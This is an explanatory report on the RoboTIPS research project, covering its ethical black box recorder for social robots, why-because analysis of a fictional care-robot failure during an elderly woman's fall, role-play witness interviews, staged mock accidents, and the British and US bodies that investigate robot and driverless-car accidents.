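# RoboTIPS robot accident investigation: the method and the mock accidents

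## How accident investigation works and why RoboTIPS applied it to social robots

RoboTIPS was a British research project on how to investigate accidents involving social robots, which work among people and interact with them. The team used the term broadly, for care robots in elderly people's homes, robot toys and self-driving cars. According to UWE Bristol's *RoboTIPS Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy*, the project ran from March 2019 to February 2024 on a fellowship that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, awarded to Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford. Her co-investigator was Alan Winfield, professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England (UWE), who works at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Bristol Robotics Lab's *Robot Ethics* lists five industry partners: Consequential Robotics, Designability, NNT Group,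 Open Bionics and Reach Robotics.

Winfield (2019) pointed out in *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that there was no established procedure for investigating robot accidents when RoboTIPS launched. If a care robot failed to call for help when its owner fell, the family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why, and the manufacturer might not have the means to find out. RoboTIPS set out to develop a data recorder for robots and a procedure in which people interpret the recording alongside other evidence. To try out both, the team planned three mock accidents for investigators to examine as if they were real. One was set in assisted living, one involved a toy and one involved a driverless car (later replaced by a powered exoskeleton). The team planned to use real robots, with volunteers acting as the subject of the accident, the witnesses and the investigators.

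### What the project took from aviation and healthcare

In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* (2019), Webb, Jirotka and colleagues expected that some encounters with social robots would harm people and that this would damage public confidence, so they took as their model aviation, an industry that had earned confidence despite its accidents. Airliners carry one recorder that logs flight data several times a second and another that records the sounds of the cockpit. To make flying safer, investigators have to interpret these recordings together with what witnesses and experts tell them, and Webb and colleagues wanted robot accidents to be investigated in the same way. RoboTIPS's *project information* page adds that an investigation should keep a single accident from turning people against social robots altogether. That aim is in slight tension with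 honest inquiry, which may find that people had good reason to lose confidence.

The fullest account of the method is a 2021 book chapter by Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, *Robot Accident Investigation*. It draws most of its detail from aviation and healthcare. The chapter calls for robot accidents to be investigated as rigorously as air or rail accidents, but says little about how rail investigators work. Aviation has a longer history of investigation than healthcare, with a national agency as early as 1915 and international conventions from the mid-20th century. Staff of the English National Health Service report more than two million safety incidents a year, of which around 50,000 cause moderate to severe harm or death.

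Investigators in these industries ask what happened, why it happened, and what has to change so that it does not happen again. They establish what happened from instruments, documents and interviews. To explain why, they must look beyond the immediate failure to weaknesses in how people designed and ran the system. For this step the chapter adopts why-because analysis, which draws causes as a graph. The chapter puts the most emphasis on the last question. An investigation examines past events to produce practical recommendations.

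Most accident investigations never make the news. National bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board spend months or years on a major accident and can examine regulators and the dealings between companies. Airlines and hospitals run hundreds or thousands of smaller internal investigations each year, which take days or weeks and usually cover only the organisation itself. Many concern near misses, failures that could have caused harm but did not. In the chapter's example, a badly specified maintenance procedure leads to a technical fault, and the pilots have to abandon a take-off.

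Driverless cars now also have near misses, which investigators can examine without waiting for an injury. On 6 November 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a query covering 2,895 Waymo robotaxis to find out whether a software fix had prevented them from driving past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, and that most of the incidents in the query happened after the date Waymo gave for the fix being fully in place.

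Winfield and colleagues organise the causes using the "Swiss cheese" model from James Reason's work on organisational accidents. In this model, safety depends on several layers of defence, such as backup systems, alarms, operator training, management decisions and regulation. Every layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Investigators therefore examine each layer and ask how its weaknesses arose, rather than stopping at the person who made the last mistake.

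Investigators should therefore keep learning separate from blame. In aviation, nobody may use the information from a major accident investigation to punish individuals or to pursue legal claims against a company. Many airlines and hospitals have a safety team outside the chain of command, and managers generally may not use its files to discipline staff. These rules exist because staff who fear punishment will not speak openly. The wrong person can also be blamed. The chapter cites M. C. Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure they only partly controlled.

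It is less clear that RoboTIPS had a way to keep the two apart. The chapter describes the aviation rule but proposes no legal equivalent for robots. Elsewhere, the team recommends its recorder for establishing accountability and responsibility, and the University of Oxford's *RoboTIPS* page lists new concepts of liability among the project's intended results. A manufacturer that expects its recordings to be used in court has a reason to record as little as possible.

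### Are accidents with social robots more likely?

Winfield and colleagues forecast that social robots will have more accidents, per robot deployed, than industrial ones. Industrial robots typically work inside safety cages, in surroundings designed for them, and their operators must take training courses. Social robots move around near people, which the authors consider the greatest risk. Their users may be children, or frail, or disabled, and may have had no more preparation than they would for a household appliance. Homes and streets are cluttered and keep changing. The authors also count psychological harm, because a user may come to believe that the robot cares, rely on it too much, or lose privacy or dignity.

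Closeness, untrained users and messy surroundings are reasons to expect more collisions and failures. Including psychological harm widens the definition of "accident", which raises the count even if the robots are no more dangerous. Anyone testing the forecast has to say which definition they are using, and the available statistics cover almost only physical injury.

The chapter's figures are dated, as they had already appeared in the preprint that Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) released in May 2020. At that time some 2.4 million industrial robots were in use worldwide, yet a search for "robot" in a US government list of workplace accidents since 1984 returned only 43 cases, 29 of them fatal. A Finnish study had found 25 severe accidents between 1989 and 2006. Robotic surgery had 144 reported deaths in more than 1.75 million procedures. For robots that mix with the public, the preprint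 listed only six deaths in self-driving cars since 2016 and an accident in which a security robot bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall, which Winfield and colleagues knew about only because a national newspaper had covered it.

Even deaths at work are hard to count. The chapter cites a National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) figure of 61 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2015. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* now gives 41 for 1992 to 2017, even though that period includes the earlier one. Either the two counts define "robot-related" differently or one of them is wrong.

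The number of factory robots has meanwhile doubled, reaching five million according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). There is no clear sign that injuries have risen with it. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims involving a robot. The yearly number fell by 51% over the period, and by 66% in manufacturing. In services it rose from six to eight, which could easily be due to chance, and 98 of the 158 service claims came from agency workers placed in manufacturing. Healthcare and social assistance, where claims involving care robots would be expected to appear, had 12 claims in the twenty years.

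Industrial records give some support to the forecast about closeness. Of the Ohio claims, 336 involved an uncaged robot and 150 a caged one. The descriptions of the other 590 weren't detailed enough to tell, and the risks can't be compared without knowing how many robots had cages. In Finland, only about a fifth of the severe accidents happened while the robot was running undisturbed. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) found 77 accidents in US severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022, 23 of them with mobile robots. These findings fit the view that people get hurt when they enter a robot's working space, and a social robot has no working space that people stay out of.

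But these records cover people at work. A child in a shopping mall or a pensioner in her own kitchen would not appear in them. Driverless cars are the one kind of social robot with a substantial public record, because NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since June 2021. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 separate crashes in which the automated system was on during the preceding 30 seconds. According to Espeland (2026), who presented the same data, the crashes date from July 2021 to June 2025. Espeland's presentation expressly makes no safety claims, and the data could hardly support any. As NHTSA explains, companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the number of crashes can't be converted into a rate.

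Press reports are still the record of accidents involving humanoid robots. In June 2026, a humanoid robot accidentally kicked a child during a martial arts display in China. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, treated the video as a reason to reopen the discussion of humanoid safety. The headline above Herda (2026), *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*, a report for a Slovak business daily, described who was to blame as the key question. An air accident investigator would not begin with that question. Few humanoid robots are in ordinary homes so far. CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026) reports that institutions and companies bought most of that year's output to develop AI models.

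Like the statistics, the research is biased towards physical harm. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, with fewer on standards or on social and ethical questions. The forecast is therefore plausible but untested. Testing it would require a count of accidents with social robots and a measure of how much people use them, and outside driverless cars even the count is missing. Winfield and colleagues recognised this gap and said that a record of all such accidents, including near misses, was urgently needed.

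### The ethical black box

A register would show how often accidents happen, but to find out why a particular one happened, investigators need to know what the robot was doing. For this, the team proposed the ethical black box (EBB), a data recorder modelled on aircraft flight recorders. They called it "ethical" because they considered it unethical to deploy a robot without one. Put simply, every robot collects data from sensors, makes decisions based on them, and sends commands to its motors. The EBB records all three with timestamps. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's operation.

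The chapter's example is Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. An EBB for Pepper would store sampled camera images, sound from the microphones, accelerometer readings and touches on the chest-mounted screen. It would store both the commands to the motors and the actual positions of the joints, so that an investigator could distinguish a bad command from a good one that the body failed to carry out. It would also record speech and screen output, battery level, the state of the internet connection, the robot's position in the room and the high-level decisions of its software. Ideally, it would keep both the raw sound of spoken commands and the speech recogniser's transcript, so that an investigator could check whether the robot had misrecognised a command.

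A recorder's storage is finite, so new data overwrite the oldest. Flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, and some car recorders hold as little as 30 seconds. That may be enough for a sudden collision, but if a fault develops over weeks, the recorder will have overwritten most of the relevant data. A robot that keeps running after an accident also keeps overwriting the evidence.

The chapter left the technical specification for later. In May 2022, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published version 0.1 of an open standard, free for anyone to implement, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* and asked for comments. By then the team had built and tested model recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO. The draft divides the recorder's contents into three kinds of record.

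| Record | How many | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | Name and manufacturer of the robot, contact details of a responsible person, version of the EBB |
| Data data | One | Number of stored records, dates and times of the oldest and newest, place for the next one |
| Robot data | As many as fit | Sensor readings, motor commands and positions, images, sound, user commands, replies, decisions |

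Each record has a date, a time and a checksum (a short code that shows whether the data have changed). Robot data also include the robot's own clock time, in case it differs from the recorder's. The draft's suggested default is to save motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and user commands as they occur. These intervals are long compared with a flight recorder's. A person can fall to the floor in less than two seconds, so the moment of contact may come between two records.

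In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) called the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format. It leaves out the hardware, including the rugged casing that the chapter had described, and has no rules on who may read recordings made in somebody's home. Manufacturers or operators choose their own numeric codes for a robot's decisions, so an investigator needs their help to interpret the codes. The checksum is non-cryptographic, so it is good for catching accidental corruption but offers little protection against deliberate tampering. The draft also specifies a 64-bit checksum but provides only a 32-bit field for it.

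A more serious problem is that the only operational data the draft requires in a robot data record is the robot's clock time. A manufacturer could comply without logging any decisions or motor commands, and investigators would then find it as hard as before to work out why the robot acted as it did. The team had also hoped that the EBB would let a robot answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but according to a footnote in the draft, the robot would then have to read its own recorder, which breaks the one-way rule. The draft also has no field for the robot's position, which was requested in the chapter. A manufacturer would have to record it in a free field of its own design or leave investigators to work out from other data where the robot was at the time of an accident.

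## The proposed method, worked through on a fictional fall at home

The team also proposed a procedure for using the recorder. Winfield and colleagues take the procedure's four stages from conventional accident investigation: investigators gather information, analyse the facts, draw conclusions and, if necessary, have remedies put in place. They illustrate it with an invented accident in which Rose, an elderly woman in a retirement complex, falls in her flat and her care robot does not call for help.

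### From evidence to a causal graph

Investigators begin by collecting witness testimony, the recorder's data, forensic evidence and information about the setting. Because witnesses can be unreliable, Winfield and colleagues say that forensic evidence should ideally support any causal inference based on testimony.

To analyse the facts, they adopt why-because analysis, which Peter Ladkin and others developed. It produces a graph in which every box is an event or condition and every arrow links a cause to its effect. In the flow chart from RVS, a research group at Bielefeld University, investigators split the collected statements into single events, discard presumptions, and give each remaining fact a number and a source reference. They then pair causes with effects in a "why-because list". The list also includes unevents, things that should have happened but did not, such as an alarm that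 nobody raised.

Next the investigators decide what the accident was and put it at the top of the graph as the "topnode". An investigation can have more than one topnode. The investigators work downwards from there, looking for the causes of the accident and then for the causes of those causes, until the graph is detailed enough. A textbook chapter, *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, gives 20 to 150 as the typical number of relevant facts.

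Each arrow has to pass a counterfactual test. A is a "necessary causal factor" in B if B would not have happened without A, with everything else the same. If B would still have happened, or even could have, A is not a necessary causal factor. The textbook's example is a Lufthansa Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 and hit an earth bank. One pilot died when he struck the cockpit interior. He would almost certainly not have struck it if the bank had not been there, so the arrow linking the bank to that impact passes the test.

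Another test, described by Sanders in *Why-Because Analysis*, checks for missing causes by asking whether the effect must occur once all the listed causes are present. If it might not, the graph is incomplete. Investigators can also prove a graph formally correct, though according to RVS most users feel no need to.

The method is attractive because investigators must defend each arrow separately, so a colleague can dispute one without rejecting the rest. They must still judge what would have happened in circumstances that never occurred. A passenger at Warsaw died from carbon monoxide, and the textbook's author could not say whether he would have lived if he hadn't breathed it, since a cabin free of smoke implied a very different accident. The author accepted the pathologist's finding instead.

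### The evidence in Rose's flat

Rose's neighbour Barbara finds her on the floor and calls for medical help. An investigation team photographs the flat. Sensors there track Rose's movements and pass data to the robot through a central hub. The robot fetches drinks, reminds Rose to take her medicine and lets her control the television by voice.

Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high kitchen cupboard and slipping. She remembers nothing after that and does not know where the robot was. She had not put on her fall alarm bracelet that day. Barbara was too shocked to notice much and does not recall seeing the robot. A paramedic saw it moving "aimlessly" between the living area and the kitchen. The team infers from the paramedics' account of Rose's condition that she was too weak to make the robot hear her from more than two metres away.

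The complex's manager explains how residents set up smart homes and robots. Michelle, a cleaner employed by the complex, was the last person to see Rose before the fall and found her cheerful. Michelle had done her usual weekly clean, which included wiping the whole robot with disinfectant, as the complex required. She thinks the robot was in the living room most of the time but isn't sure. Rose's doctor reports limited mobility, arthritis and growing forgetfulness, but no acute concerns.

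Data from the ethical black box, which no witness could have supplied, show that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub over the previous 24 hours, including around the time of the fall. Its camera and other navigation sensors appeared to be producing faulty data, and it had not registered the fall. It had said aloud several times that it needed help because it could not connect, but nobody had acted on this. The team thinks Rose probably did not understand the problem.

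The chapter doesn't report where the robot was when Rose fell, although the recorder logs its location. It also doesn't explain how the team knew the time of the fall, which the robot had not registered. Since Rose remembers nothing after slipping, there is no evidence that she called out. Sound from the robot's microphones might have settled that.

### Two accidents and four routes to an alarm

The team's graph has two topnodes. Accident 1 is the fall, which the team traces to Rose's decision to reach for the high cupboard. Accident 2 is the robot's failure to raise the alarm. The graph shows four routes for raising it, all of which failed.

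| Route to an alarm | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The robot hears Rose call | It was too far away, probably because without the hub it had no data on where she was |
| The robot's own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them |
| The bracelet signals a fall | Rose was not wearing it, and its signal also goes through the hub |
| The home's sensors detect the fall | Their data could not reach the robot without the hub |

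Even if the robot had heard Rose or detected her fall, it would have needed the same connection to send the alarm. In the Swiss cheese model, reliance on the hub is a hole in the same place in every layer.

The team concludes that the robot did not cause Rose's fall, that it failed in one of its main safeguarding functions, and that the smart home's infrastructure contributed significantly to that failure. The first conclusion relies on Rose's account. She was standing on a chair in the kitchen while a robot with faulty navigation sensors was moving about the flat. She would probably have noticed if it had bumped the chair, but the robot's recorded position and accelerometer readings could have ruled out a collision, and the team reports neither.

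### Applying the counterfactual test

Winfield and colleagues present the finished graph without the individual tests. The tests below are not theirs, and they are harder than one would expect from the graph.

Without the disinfectant, the sensors would probably have worked if they had no other fault, but nobody in the story examines them. The log covers only 24 hours, so it could show a change after that day's clean but not gradual damage over months. Even if the sensors had worked and everything else had stayed the same, the robot could not have sent an alarm because the connection was down. By the strict test, the damaged sensors were therefore not a necessary causal factor in Accident 2.

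Now suppose the hub connection had held, but the robot's sensors were still damaged and Rose still had no bracelet on. The outcome depends on how fall detection worked, which the chapter leaves ambiguous. The graph treats the home's sensors as a separate route. If they could detect a fall by themselves, the robot would have raised the alarm, so the lost connection passes the test. But the text describes fall detection as relying only "in part" on the home's sensors. If the robot also needed its own sensors, it would have missed the fall anyway. The lost connection then fails the test too, and neither fault counts as a cause of the silence, although either was enough to produce it.

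Philosophers call this overdetermination, and *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* acknowledges it as a known problem for the test. At Warsaw, fire and impact both damaged the aircraft. It would still have been damaged without the fire, so the test wrongly rules out the fire as a cause. The textbook advises recognising such cases in advance and establishing the causal relation in some other way. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe a more systematic solution, which is to test each cause while assuming the other was absent. If the hub connection is assumed to work, the alarm depends on the sensors, so the sensor fault counts as a cause. The connection fault also counts, because the alarm depends on the connection when the sensors are assumed to work.

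Investigators who applied the simple test mechanically could rule out the disinfectant and the forgotten bracelet as causes, because the hub would have blocked the alarm anyway. The complex might then repair the hub but leave Rose with a robot that cannot detect a fall.

The connection was also intermittent. Rose lay on the floor for some time, and if the connection came back in that time, a robot that had detected her fall could have sent a late alarm. In that case the damaged sensors would pass even the simple test. The recorder's time stamps would show how long each interruption lasted, but the chapter gives no times.

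### The recommendations

The team makes six recommendations, in order of priority:

1. Give the robot a backup means of communication, such as a module that sends messages over the mobile phone network.
2. When the robot loses its WiFi connection, have it alert a maintenance engineer through the backup instead of telling Rose. The team considers this equally important.
3. Enable the hub to make an emergency call directly, for instance by landline, when the bracelet detects a fall.
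4. Make the robot's microphones more sensitive.
5. Have the robot remind Rose every day to put on her bracelet.
6. Advise the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot.

The order is sensible because the first three recommendations remove the dependence on a single connection, and changes that rely on someone remembering something come last. The advice to the cleaner is weak because Michelle was following the complex's infection-control instructions. The recommendation should go to whoever wrote them, or to the manufacturer, who could specify a safe cleaning product. The microphones matter only if Rose called out. None of the six recommendations would prevent the fall itself, but moving the things Rose needs to a lower shelf would help prevent one and cost nothing.

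Winfield and colleagues invented both the evidence and the findings. They made every clue useful, and no witness lies or contradicts another. The case therefore illustrates the method but does not test it. To test it, investigators would have to work from evidence without knowing the answer, and the project's mock accidents were meant to let them do that.

### Who should be on the team

Winfield and colleagues propose a team of five:

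- an independent lead investigator with experience of accidents
- an independent expert on human-robot interaction
- an independent expert on robot hardware and software
- a senior manager from the place where the accident happened
- a senior engineer from the robot's manufacturer

Depending on the accident, a child psychologist or a senior healthcare specialist might join them.

The manufacturer is included because investigators would need its help to obtain a social robot's data and understand how it works. Investigators of recent crashes involving automated driving needed the manufacturer to supply data from its proprietary logger and explain the system, although earlier teams had investigated fatal crashes caused by sleepy drivers without car makers. The manager knows the building, the staff and the routines, and is well placed to see that changes are made.

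But both have a stake in the result. In Rose's case, the manufacturer would prefer a finding about the bracelet or the disinfectant to one about the robot's lack of a backup connection. The complex had ordered the disinfecting, so it would prefer a finding about the robot. The manager of the complex is also a witness. And Michelle would have to describe her cleaning to a senior manager from her own employer. Airlines and hospitals avoid this problem by having separate safety teams.

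The three independent members have a majority, but they may depend on the engineer to interpret the data. It would be safer if the manufacturer and the complex provided data, answered questions and commented on a draft, while only the independent members interviewed staff and decided the findings. The independent software expert should also be able to read the raw log without the manufacturer's help.

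### Which body would investigate

When the chapter appeared in 2021, no British agency investigated accidents with social robots. Winfield and colleagues suggested that a care home could report such an accident to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, and to the Health and Safety Executive, since a care home is also a workplace. They doubted that either had the expertise and thought both would need to set up robot accident branches. After an accident in a private home, people could turn only to the manufacturer.

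England has an independent investigator for healthcare, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). According to the government's fact sheet on the *Health Bill*, it investigates patient safety incidents in both NHS and private healthcare to learn lessons rather than determine liability. Its remit would cover a surgical robot, but probably not Rose's fall unless the robot was part of her healthcare.

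HSSIB's future is uncertain. HSSIB (2026) expects to become a separate unit within the CQC, and TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* records the July 2026 debate on the provision that would abolish it as a body. Pulse Today reports that the transfer will take effect only when the government is satisfied that the CQC has improved. The CQC warned in May of a conflict of interest between investigating and regulating, according to Healthcare Management's *Health Bill risks ‘patient safety bonfire’, Lib Dems claim*.

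Britain has passed a law for driverless cars that provides what the chapter wanted. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must appoint inspectors to find the causes of incidents without determining blame or liability. They may investigate near misses as well as collisions. They can demand information, order people to leave evidence undisturbed and, normally with a warrant, search premises. They can also require the police to let them interview a witness first. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to two years in prison. The Act covers only authorised automated vehicles, so under it a care robot's manufacturer has no comparable duty to an investigator.

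Much of the detail is still to come. Almost all of the Act's provisions depend on secondary legislation, according to the law firm SHMA (2026). In June 2026, Lightwood (2026) was still reporting to Parliament on progress in implementing the Act, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, modelled the inspectors on the existing air, marine and rail branches. They would make non-binding recommendations, and a "firewall" would stop the regulator from obtaining their evidence. The document lists manufacturers as parties for inspectors to consult, not as members of the team.

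The department's five stages begin with securing the scene, which the chapter's four stages don't include. Rose's robot was still moving around when the paramedics arrived. Someone should have stopped it safely and saved its log before new data or a reset erased any of it.

The government also plans a more general road investigator, the Road Safety Investigation Branch. Highways Magazine traces it to a 2022 proposal for a body that would investigate individual collisions and evaluate self-driving technology. The government scaled the plan back in 2024 and has since revived it to study patterns of collisions and injuries. The bulletin *DfT Road Safety Strategy published* calls it "data-led". The branch's work could help supply the missing statistics, but only for roads.

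The chapter's examples from outside Britain are also all from transport. Its EU example is the 2010 rule on air accident evidence. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had investigated five accidents with automated vehicles by the time the chapter was written, and could draw on its experience with aircraft. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot impose them. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues recount in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* that, after crashes involving Teslas, it asked the road safety regulator NHTSA for stricter guidelines. NHTSA can pursue a recall, as with Waymo's robotaxis, but that is a regulator's inquiry into a company's product. Neither agency's transport work would help Rose's family.

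### Whether to publish the logs

Winfield and colleagues admire the openness of aviation, where companies share safety data on the principle that "anybody's accident is everybody's accident". Aviation also restricts the use of evidence from investigations. In healthcare, HSSIB must similarly keep its evidence within the organisation, and that evidence is inadmissible in legal or regulatory proceedings. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence to disclose an inspector's information without authority or to use it for another purpose. But ministers can make regulations to authorise disclosure and determine whether the information is admissible in court, so the strength of the protection depends on rules not yet written.

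Falco and colleagues, who include Winfield, Jirotka and a former NTSB chairman, go further than aviation on disclosure. Airlines report individual incidents voluntarily, and the public sees only aggregate analysis that an aviation safety committee has approved. Falco and colleagues propose mandatory publication of anonymous black-box data so that independent researchers can study it. They also want the records to help assign accountability and expect insurers and courts to use them, whereas aviation's rule is meant to prevent investigation evidence from being used that way.

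Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) presents a stronger version, in which companies would have to publish information from interviews as well as recorder data. It leaves out the condition of anonymity. If Michelle knew her account of the disinfectant would be published, she would have good reason to say less.

The proposal is more convincing for technical data. A list of hub failures and sensor errors would help any manufacturer whose robot depends on a home hub, and would reveal little about Rose. Camera images, sound and a record of her movements are much more sensitive, and her neighbours could still recognise her if her name were removed.

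## The same fall with human witnesses: online interviews and a staged Pepper accident

Winfield and colleagues invented the neighbour in Rose's case, so they could decide what she remembered. From 2020 the RoboTIPS team used real people as witnesses instead, first on video calls and later in a mock flat with a Pepper robot.

In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) originally planned to begin with an accident staged in a flat. They would hire an actor to play an 85-year-old woman living alone in a retirement village. Someone with no background in robotics would play the neighbour, knowing that the exercise was about robots in assisted living but not that there would be an accident. A healthcare professional would play the paramedic and treat the visit as a normal emergency call. The neighbour and paramedic would write down what they had seen, and outside investigators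 would then have one day to work out what had happened, while the researchers filmed them for later analysis.

According to Winfield, the team was ready to try this when the pandemic closed the laboratory. The team instead rehearsed the story in online events, including a radio play for an Oxford podcast, and looked for a way to question witnesses remotely.

### Playing the neighbour on a video call

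*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting "Virtual Witness Testimony" interviews in detail. In November 2020, one researcher interviewed 22 people individually over Zoom within ten days. Most calls took 25 to 45 minutes. The team found participants through a website for research volunteers and excluded anyone with a degree in robotics or medicine, because it wanted lay witnesses. Each participant played Rose's neighbour, a 70-year-old with sore knees. Sixteen of the 22 were 35 or younger, and all had a degree or were studying for one.

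The team also had an ethical reason for starting online. Nobody knew how much finding an injured woman beside a robot that might have hurt her would upset people. Drawings on a screen seemed a safe way to find out, and the team asked the illustrators not to make them look like photographs or show any visible injuries on Rose.

The format comes from role-playing games in which a game master describes a scene, the player decides what to do, and the game master says what happens next. Webb and colleagues consulted an experienced game master, then wrote a script and a decision tree covering the choices participants were likely to make.

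The researcher first showed the participant a communal area, then Rose with a bingo prize, then the participant's own flat, which had a robot in it. Together they went through the icons on the robot's body. The team had placed a fall detection icon among the others so that participants would learn about the function without guessing that it mattered. Participants gave the robot a name and practised talking to it by asking the time.

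The participants then went next door to collect Rose for bingo. She did not answer, and they decided how to get in. Inside, they saw a drawing of Rose on the floor with her robot nearby, and the researcher asked what they could see and what they would do. Whatever they said to the robot, it gave the same reply, asking for help because it could not connect to the internet. If a participant ignored the robot, the researcher had it move closer and say this, so that every participant heard it.

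After an ambulance had taken Rose to hospital, the researcher removed the drawing and moved the story to the next day, though only minutes had passed in reality. The manager of the complex wanted to know what the neighbour had done and seen, what might have happened to Rose, and what her robot had been saying or doing.

### What the witnesses noticed and what they left out

Every participant who got inside tried to find medical help for Rose. Their dealings with the robots varied more:

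| Response | Participants (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Mentioned Rose's robot without prompting | 19 |
| Saw at once from its greyed-out icons that it could not make a call | 6 |
| Went back to use their own robot to call for help | 7 |
| Tried to find the fault or get Rose's robot back online | 7 |
| Said they would not try to reconnect it | 6 |
| Asked Rose's robot what had happened | 2 |
| Suggested that the robot had collided with Rose | 2 |

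Of the seven who tried to fix the connection, some looked for a reset button and others called a member of staff. Restarting a real robot could clear the fault that investigators need to see. Investigators should therefore ask the first people on the scene whether they touched the robot, and a recorder should log restarts.

In their testimony, some participants did not mention what they had said to Rose, how they had called for help or what they had seen in her room. Several did not recall the robot speaking or coming closer, even when the researcher's question gave them a strong hint by assuming that the robot had been saying or doing something.

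Webb and colleagues suggest that participants may have forgotten these details or thought them too ordinary to mention. They do not say how many people they mean by "several". They had recordings of both halves of every interview, so they could have counted the omissions by comparing what each participant did with what they later reported. Without that count, the study shows that witnesses can omit such details within minutes, but not how often they do.

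Even so, it gives a good reason to record what a robot says. In Rose's fictional case, the investigators knew about the robot's requests for help only from the recorder. In the interviews, some of the real people who heard almost the same request did not report it.

### How far to trust the interviews

Webb and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the study. In their original scenario, Rose had bruises on her legs and the robot was moving backwards and forwards beside her, which hinted at a collision. Still pictures could not show the movement, so the team largely dropped this part. The fact that only two people suggested a collision is therefore very weak evidence of how readily witnesses would suspect a real robot.

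Participants also knew what the study was about. The recruitment notice mentioned robots going wrong, and the interview opened with a question about social robots. The authors suspect that some people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Only two said they would check whether Rose's door was unlocked, while several went back for their robot without trying the handle. The 19 who noticed Rose's robot had just spent several minutes discussing a similar one, so a neighbour without that preparation might pay it less attention.

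This bias makes the gaps in recall more striking, because people who expected questions about a robot should have remembered it better than most. But the participants were at home or at work, with phones and other people around them, and not all of them took the story seriously. One joked about finding someone else to go to bingo with. The authors accept that poor concentration may explain some of the lack of detail in the testimony. A sentence read out by a narrator is also easier to miss than a real robot rolling towards you, but a real neighbour would be frightened and busy with Rose, so it is hard to say whether real witnesses would remember more or less.

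Participants' experiences also differed, which limits how closely the interviews can be compared. Those who sent a member of staff into the flat had fewer decisions to make afterwards, because the staff member took charge. The script also caused smaller problems. Some international participants did not know what bingo was, and a number of people assumed their own robot had come with them to Rose's door.

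None of the 22 participants showed signs of distress, which encouraged the team to go on to a staged accident. This result is weak evidence that a staged accident would be harmless, because the drawings were mild and the warning in the recruitment notice let anxious people stay away.

For follow-up studies, Webb and colleagues wanted a longer delay before the testimony, and a version in which people with medical or first-aid training played the first responder. They also planned to test whether people who disliked robots were quicker to blame one. They will need to recheck their figures for that, because their four groups of participants, sorted by opinion of social robots, add up to 24 people. They also intended to compare the online testimony with testimony from the staged accident, but do not seem to have published that comparison.

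### The procedure for staging an accident

The team staged its first accident in 2022 but did not publish the procedure until two years later, in a paper about the last of its three mock accidents. Winfield (2024), in *New paper*, confirms that this was the first time the method had appeared in full. As Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, set it out, it has five parts:

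1. Volunteers play the subject, the direct witnesses (who see the accident or discover it) and the indirect witnesses, such as a manager or the manufacturer's representative.
2. The team briefs the volunteers only on their own roles. The exception is the subject, who learns the whole scenario, including the safety arrangements, so as not to be afraid.
3. Nobody learns lines. The volunteers wait in a side room until shortly before the stage manager needs them, then improvise in character. The stage manager prompts any action that the story depends on.
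4. If the subject is supposed to get hurt, the stage manager stops the action at that moment and the subject is helped into the position they would have ended up in. The team assesses the risks beforehand and needs approval from a university ethics committee.
5. The investigators are volunteers too. Ideally the lead investigator has experience of accidents, but knowledge of robots is not essential. They know only what type of robot is involved, and they arrive on the same day, after the enactment is over.

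Engineers have long staged accidents without people. They crash cars with dummies inside, and they once ran a train into a flask built to carry nuclear fuel. Researchers have also used a manikin to simulate industrial robot accidents to study the effect on workers' safety training. Winfield and colleagues wanted testimony, which manikins and computer simulations cannot provide, so they used human witnesses. They believe they were the first in their field to stage both an accident and its investigation with real people and real robots.

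The RoboTIPS researchers say the investigation is real even though the accident is simulated. The investigators have a real problem to solve because they did not see the accident and have not been told what happened. They interview witnesses and read the robot's log, asking the same questions they would after a real accident. The researchers acknowledge that a real investigation would take weeks or months instead of part of a day, and would have a team of more than two.

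An apparently earlier draft of the paper by Winfield, Webb and colleagues had a third item on this list, that the findings have no direct consequences in the real world, followed by three question marks. The published version omits this item, although it may be the most important difference. Volunteers have nothing to lose by being frank, so a mock accident cannot test whether the method gets honest answers from people who have something to lose.

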